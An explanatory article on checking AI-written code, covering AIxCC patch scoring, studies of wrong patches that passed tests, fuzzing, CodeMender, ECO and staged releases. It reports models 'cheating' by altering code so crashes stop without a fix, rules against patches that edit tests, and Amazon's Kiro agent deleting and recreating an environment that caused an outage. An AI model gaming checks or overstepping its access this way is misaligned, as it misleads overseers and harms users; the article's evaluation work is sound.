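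DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organisers judged a patch. They applied it to the original code, built the program and ran all available functional tests, some of which the teams might not have seen. After the deadline, they replayed the crash inputs that they and all the teams had produced. This is stricter than replaying only a team's own input, because a patch that blocks one route to a flaw fails if another team has found a second route.

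The rules also banned some ways of passing without fixing the code. A patch could not change the functional tests or the program that feeds inputs to the code, and it could not hide a problem in an unrealistic way. The guide's example is a program that releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would use more and more memory as it ran.

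To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied each team's score on a challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with half of its submissions accurate kept 94% of its points, and a team with a quarter accurate kept 68%. The penalty was mild but affected the ranking. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, calculates that Theori lost 16.3 points to it and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

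### Testing accepted patches again

*SoK* also measured how many wrong patches pass automatic checks. Two simpler agents, Claude Code and a specialised patching agent, received the crash inputs for the competition's vulnerabilities. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then read every patch that had compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57.

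Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. For example, when a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent would cap the number of iterations instead of correcting the loop. Others blocked only one way of triggering the flaw or changed what the program does. One patch to an image decoder stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour. Another created a new bug by removing an instruction that released memory.

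PVBench, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, checks patches with developers' new tests instead of reviewers. It covers 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. Three repair systems, each run with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 2,952 patches that passed the usual check, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the new tests.

As with SWE-bench, the new tests may have rejected some correct patches. One of the tests for the library libxml2 requires the exact text of an error message, so a patch that safely rejected the same file with a differently worded message would fail. The new tests also accepted some wrong patches. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 172 of them wrong because they merely bypassed a check in the program. If every patch that failed the new tests was also wrong, about 48% of the patches that passed the usual check were wrong.

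A stronger method is to search for an input that defeats each accepted patch. *P2Patch* (2026) did this for 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java and found a way around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The system then added the new input to the requirements and repaired the program again. On security tests not used in the repair, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 78.1% to 84.7%, counting only attacks that the official fix blocks.

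| Stronger check | Accepted patches that failed |
|---|---|
| Developers' new tests (Yu and colleagues) | 42.3% |
| Two human reviewers, Claude Code's patches (*SoK*) | 37.7% |
| Two human reviewers, the other agent's patches (*SoK*) | 45.6% |
| Search for a new attack (*P2Patch*) | 41% of runs |

The figures are close, but they cover different faults. A search for attacks can miss that a patch removes a feature, and a test that checks for one correct result can miss a second way to reach the flaw. The reviewers looked for both kinds of fault.

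Meta's AutoPatchBench benchmark includes stronger checks. It consists of vulnerabilities that Google's automatic testing found in C and C++ programs (142, according to Meta's documentation). Meta (2025) checks each patch by searching for further crashes and comparing the patched program's internal behaviour with that of a trusted fix. In its tests, Meta saw models "cheating" by removing or changing code in ways that prevented the crash without fixing its cause.

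Replaying the proof of concept more carefully does not have the same effect. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) required that the proof of concept work on the original program, fail after the patch and work again after the patch was removed. The last step shows that the patch, not a change in the test environment, made the proof of concept fail. All 23 patches passed, but a patch that simply deleted the vulnerable feature would also pass. The researchers also relied on the agent's own transcript of each run instead of rerunning the programs themselves, and they say the result does not measure correctness in general.

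### What static analysers detect

A *static analyser* examines code without running it. One common technique marks all data from outside the program and follows it through the code. The analyser reports a possible injection in `find_joined` because the name flows into the text of a database command, which does not happen in `find_param`. The analyser needs no test input, and it can cover error handling and other code that tests rarely reach.

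A scanner can report only what its rules describe. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) uses a very simple scanner that searches Python code for seven risky patterns, such as `eval()`, which runs a piece of text as code. Each pattern it finds lowers a program's security score by a seventh. `find_joined` contains none of these patterns, so it would get a perfect score. A harmless program that applies `eval()` to fixed text written by the programmer would lose points.

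Better analysers follow data instead of matching text, but Rice's theorem means they still have to approximate. They may warn about a path that the program can never take, or lose track of data that passes through an unfamiliar library. They also can't detect a missing permission check unless somebody has specified who is allowed to do what.

Somebody then has to sort the real warnings from the false ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers sent the systems 13 reports in the style of a static analyser, 5 of them deliberately wrong. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement assessed 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly. Three others accepted a report only if it matched a crash they had found, so they could confirm real vulnerabilities but not identify false reports.

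### What fuzzers detect

A *fuzzer* runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs. It usually starts from valid examples, changes them at random and keeps any that reach new parts of the code. Engineers combine it with a *sanitizer*, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it makes an error such as reading outside an array.

Every crash a fuzzer reports comes with an input that reproduces it, so false alarms are rare. But the fuzzer has to reach the faulty code first. Suppose a file ends with a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file. After a random change to the file, the old checksum has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of still being right, so the program rejects almost every altered file before it reaches the code behind the check. Engineers can turn off the check for testing, but complicated file formats cause similar problems.

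*SoK* tested an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted vulnerabilities, with 16 processor cores for each target and up to six hours per run. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs expected highly structured inputs, and some of their bugs made the program hang or run out of memory, both of which are difficult for fuzzers to handle. The finalists' systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer had missed, mostly because language models could read the code and write inputs in the right format.

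Which bugs testing detects also depends on the sanitizer. One of the planted bugs was an integer overflow, which the usual sanitizer for memory errors does not report, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it properly. No sanitizer for memory errors will stop a program that sends one customer's invoice to another, because the program does not crash.

Engineers can also fuzz a program after repairing it, starting from the original proof of concept, to find similar inputs that still crash it. The team Shellphish did this for five minutes per patch, and all of its scored patches were accurate, although it also filtered patches strictly in other ways. *SlicePatch* instead looks for lost features by using a fuzzer's inputs for differential testing of the original and patched programs, which helps when a project has few tests. Some differences are intended, since the patched program should respond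 differently to an attack.

### CodeMender

CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, combines these methods to find and repair vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, list the tools it can use to find the cause of a flaw and check a change:

| Tool | What it can contribute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Follows outside data to risky operations | Policies that no rule describes |
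| Fuzzing | Finds inputs that still crash the program | Harm without a crash |
| Differential testing | Finds inputs on which old and new code differ | Differences that the inputs don't trigger |
| Constraint (SMT) solvers | Show that a condition can never occur, or give an input for which it does | Code too complex to analyse |
| A language model as judge | Looks for unintended changes in behaviour | Changes that the model misreads |

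The combination is useful because a crash often happens far from its cause. In one case, the crash report showed a write past the end of an array, but the fault was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A length check where the program crashed would have passed the usual test without fixing the fault.

CodeMender also rewrites code that has no known vulnerability. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler add array bounds checks. Attackers once used an overflow in this library to break into iPhones. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that overflow and most others in the annotated code impossible to exploit. This protection does not depend on finding each bug. A failed bounds check still stops the program, but an attacker can't use the overflow to take control.

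By October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers had reviewed every patch before submission. Popa and Flynn do not report how many patches the reviewers rejected, so readers can infer little from this figure about how reliable the automatic checks were.

Google opened a preview of CodeMender to its cloud customers on 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that CodeMender scans the code, then tries to confirm each suspected vulnerability by attacking a copy of the program in a sandbox. It writes and tests a patch only for a confirmed flaw, and a model judges whether existing functions still work. A developer must approve the patch before it enters the repository.

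A week later, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. When the service finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender now tries to supply a patch along with the report, unless the project doesn't accept code written by AI. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Many wrong patches pass these three steps, which make up the usual check, so the quality of the patches depends heavily on CodeMender's other tools and on the Google engineers who read each patch during the beta phase.

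Google added more controls to CodeMender in November 2026, while it was still in preview. Customers can now run the simulated attacks in an isolated virtual machine and limit a scan to files that have changed since the last one, according to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google also added human checks on the commands that the agent runs and the files it writes on a customer's computer.

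## Review by models and people, and staged release

A developer has to approve each of CodeMender's patches before it enters a customer's repository, and many companies apply the same rule to all their code. Language models now also do some of the review, to save people time or to reject weak patches before running resource-intensive tests. After approval, operators of large services usually release a change gradually, so that a mistake affects only a few users before engineers notice it.

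### Models that review kernels before they run

Lange and colleagues report that compiling a CUDA kernel for a hardware test takes at least a minute, and that the number of GPUs limits how many tests can run at once. They therefore added three language model verifiers to their search. One checks for compilation errors, one for invalid memory accesses and one for wrong numerical results. Another model wrote the verifiers' prompts and revised them using summaries of the verifiers' mistakes.

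The search produces eight kernels per round. Each verifier votes yes or no on every kernel, and the four with the most yes votes go to a GPU for testing and timing.

The compilation verifier classified 82% of kernels correctly, the memory verifier 80% and the numerical verifier 73%. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the kernels in each set were faulty. Each set had only 30 kernels, so a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 90%. The researchers had also tuned the prompts on these kernels, which tends to inflate the scores, but they report that the verifiers did about as well on roughly 20 new kernels.

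Choosing the top four works better than requiring three yes votes. If each verifier accepts correct kernels at its measured accuracy and the verifiers' errors are independent, only 48% of the correct kernels (0.82 × 0.80 × 0.73) would get all three votes.

The verifiers raised the share of tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward calculations. They were best at removing kernels that would not compile. The compiler would have rejected those anyway, so the main benefit was saving GPU time rather than making the accepted kernels more reliable.

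### A useful filter and a weak guarantee

Suppose 60 of 100 proposed kernels are correct, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the correct kernels and rejects 80% of the faulty ones. It passes 48 correct kernels and 8 faulty ones, so the GPU tests 56 kernels instead of 100, and 86% of those it tests are correct. The search loses 12 correct kernels but can generate more, and the hardware tests can still catch the 8 faulty ones.

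The same reviewer is much less useful as the last check. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If 200 of 1,000 patches that pass a project's tests are wrong, the reviewer approves 640 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, so about one approved patch in 17 is wrong. It also rejects 160 correct patches.

Repeated attempts weaken review, just as they weaken held-out tests. An evaluator can limit how many times an agent may resubmit a patch, or have a different reviewer make the final decision.

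### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of wrong patches independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. Three copies of one model that all overlook the same errors still miss 20%.

The problem is worse when a model reviews its own code. Google's ECO, a system that makes code in the company's data centres more efficient, has its model review each edit before a person sees it. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe mistakes that the model made when it tried to remove unnecessary lookups in a *map*, a table that stores a value for each key. One looked much like this C++ code, which records the lowest price of each product:

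```cpp
// original
if (!low.contains(k)) { low[k] = price; }
else { low[k] = min(price, low[k]); }

// faulty replacement
low[k] = min(price, low[k]);
```

In C++, reading `low[k]` for a missing product creates an entry with the value 0. If a new product costs 5 euros, the original stores 5 and the replacement stores 0. The two versions agree for every product already in the table, so a test using only those products would miss the bug.

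A model that wrongly treats the two versions as equivalent may write the second and then approve it. Suppose half of a model's mistakes come from such misjudgments, and its own review catches none of these but 80% of the rest. The review then catches only 40% of all the mistakes. ECO's review uses a checklist of common errors, which can help if it makes the model consider a case it had overlooked, such as a missing key. A test with a new product would catch this bug regardless of the model's judgment.

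### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A 2026 experiment measured how many passing patches a project's maintainers would accept. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

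Human reviewers don't always agree, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' passing patches.

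Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong. Tests seldom measure length or adherence to conventions, but both matter to the people who will have to change the code later.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. However, it favored them by having the maintainers ignore missing tests. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed.

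Reviewers can also reject changes whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on Google's Agent Development Kit, which has nearly 17,000 unit tests. Engineers shipped two of the resulting optimisations and rejected four in review. The two that shipped cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and the time to load the package by 21%.

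### More changes than people can read

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that humans remain involved in AI research while models automate parts of it. In October 2026 the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code, because a person can steer a change just by describing what it should do.

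Models can write code faster than people can review it. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports a study in which the number of review requests nearly doubled and review times rose by 49%. Reviewing took up the time that developers saved in writing code.

Delays can grow much faster than the number of changes. In a simple model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and each takes a varying time to review, the average time from submission to decision is

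1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of changes the team can review per day and *λ* the number that arrive. Suppose a team can review 20 changes in an eight-hour day. If 9 arrive per day, the average change takes about 44 minutes, including the review itself. If 18 arrive, it takes four hours. If more than 20 arrive, the backlog keeps growing.

A team in this position can add reviewers, spend less time on each change or accept fewer changes for review. Spending less time is the easiest to adopt without noticing, and it makes an approval less meaningful. Filters such as ECO's self-review reduce the number of changes to review, but they mostly remove obvious mistakes. According to Lin and colleagues, the most problematic suggestions are plausible but wrong.

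### Shadow runs, canaries and rollback

Tests and reviews happen before real users depend on the new code. A *staged release* lets engineers observe it under real conditions while limiting the damage it can do. It often has four parts:

1. In a **shadow run**, the new version receives copies of real requests. Users still get the old version's answers, and a program compares the two. This is differential testing with inputs that nobody had to invent.
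2. In a **canary release**, named after the birds that miners used to detect gas, the new version answers a small share of real requests, such as 1%.
3. Engineers **compare** the canary with servers that run the old version at the same time. They look at errors, response times and the use of processors and memory.
4. If the new version is clearly worse, software **rolls back** the change by returning all traffic to the old version. Otherwise the share rises in steps to 100%.

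A shadow run needs extra computing power, and it has to be isolated from external systems. If a shadow copy of a payment service could reach the bank, it would charge customers twice.

The canary limits how many people a bad change can hurt. A service with 10 million requests per day receives about 417,000 per hour, and a 1% canary answers about 4,200 of them. If the new version failed on every request, at most 4,200 requests would fail in that hour instead of 417,000, and engineers would see the problem almost immediately.

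Smaller problems take longer to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.2%. In the first hour, engineers would expect about four failures from the old version and eight from the canary for the same number of requests, a difference that could easily be chance. After a day, they would expect about 100 and 200, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

Automatic rollback can also undo good changes. If software compares 20 independent measurements and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Engineers can require a larger difference or a second confirmation before rolling back, but then a real problem affects users for longer.

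### ECO, from suggestion to production

ECO shows how these checks work together on thousands of model-written changes. Its engineers collected past commits that had made Google's C++ code faster. The system searches functions that use a lot of computing time for inefficiencies like the ones those commits fixed, and a language model writes the edits. Most edits are small, such as replacing a copy of an object with a reference to the original or reserving memory for a list before the program fills it.

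An edit goes through the following checks:

1. Google's test system finds and runs every test in the company's shared repository that the change could affect. If the build or a test fails, ECO tries to repair the edit and abandons it if that doesn't work.
2. The model reviews the edit against its checklist. This step is there because the tests don't cover everything, and most of them don't measure speed.
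3. The owners of the code decide whether to accept it, as they do for every change at Google.
4. Services adopt the new code gradually. Google's tools watch for problems and can roll the change back automatically.
5. A profiler that samples programs across Google's data centres compares resource use before and after. Different services adopt a change at different times, so ECO tracks which running programs already contain it.

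Lin and colleagues report what happened to the edits for three kinds of inefficiency:

| Outcome | Unnecessary copies | Redundant map lookups | Missing memory reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Rejected in automatic validation | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Submitted and kept | 46.5% | 15.4% | 56.9% |
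| Submitted and rolled back | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Other | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

Human reviewers rejected more edits than the automatic checks did. They turned down three quarters of the map edits that reached a human decision. Some of the rejected edits were wrong, while others brought no speedup or didn't suit the owner's style. These figures are for Gemini Pro 1.0, a much older model than Google uses today, so newer models probably get more edits accepted.

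Across all types of edit, ECO submitted more than 6,400 commits, and engineers rolled back fewer than 0.5% of them, or at most about 32. For the three types in the table, the rollback rate was about 0.3%. The changes saved the computing power of several hundred thousand processor cores.

That is a good record, but it does not mean that 99.5% of the edits were correct. Engineers roll back a change when a person or tool notices harm, so a wrong edit in rarely used code might never be counted. The commits also averaged only about four changed lines, and a model that rewrites a whole component could have a much higher rollback rate.

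Human review sometimes made the result worse. In one case, the model reserved space for two items in a list, and the reviewer rejected the edit as a mistake. A later line in the program required the list to have exactly two items, so the edit was right. In another case, the model correctly removed a redundant lookup, but the reviewer proposed a different function. Google used the reviewer's version, processor use rose sharply, and engineers had to revert the change.

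### What a staged release can miss

Staged release protects users only if every change goes through it. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in one region after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed overly broad access rights, not the AI, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

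A canary can miss bugs that only rare inputs trigger, even when engineers follow the procedure. Suppose a bug affects one request in a million. A canary that answers 100,000 requests in a day has only a 10% chance of receiving a request that triggers it, and a single failure would go unnoticed among the 100 that occur anyway. After the full release, the service would fail in this way about ten times per day.

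Some faults appear only under conditions that don't occur during the release. A date error may appear only on 29 February, and a program that slowly uses up its memory may run for a week before it crashes. On 12 June 2025, much of Google Cloud failed because of code that had passed a staged release. According to the company's incident report, engineers had added a check on customers' usage limits two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed during the release. When somebody added one with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

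Google doesn't attribute the code to a language model in its report, but code written by a model would have passed in the same way. Engineers can reduce this risk by placing new code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that lets them turn it on for a few users at a time, and by releasing changes to data and settings as gradually as changes to code.

*Silent data corruption*, in which a program stores wrong values without reporting an error, is harder to notice. If a shop released the faulty price table from the earlier example, every new product would get a lowest price of 0. The program would not crash and might run faster, so a canary that measured only errors and speed would look like a success.

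Rolling back would not repair the table, because the old code keeps the lower of the new price and the stored one. A product with a stored price of 0 would stay at 0. The shop would have to restore a backup or recalculate the table from the original prices. A shadow run could have exposed the bug with the first new product, but only if it compared the stored values as well as the answers sent to users.
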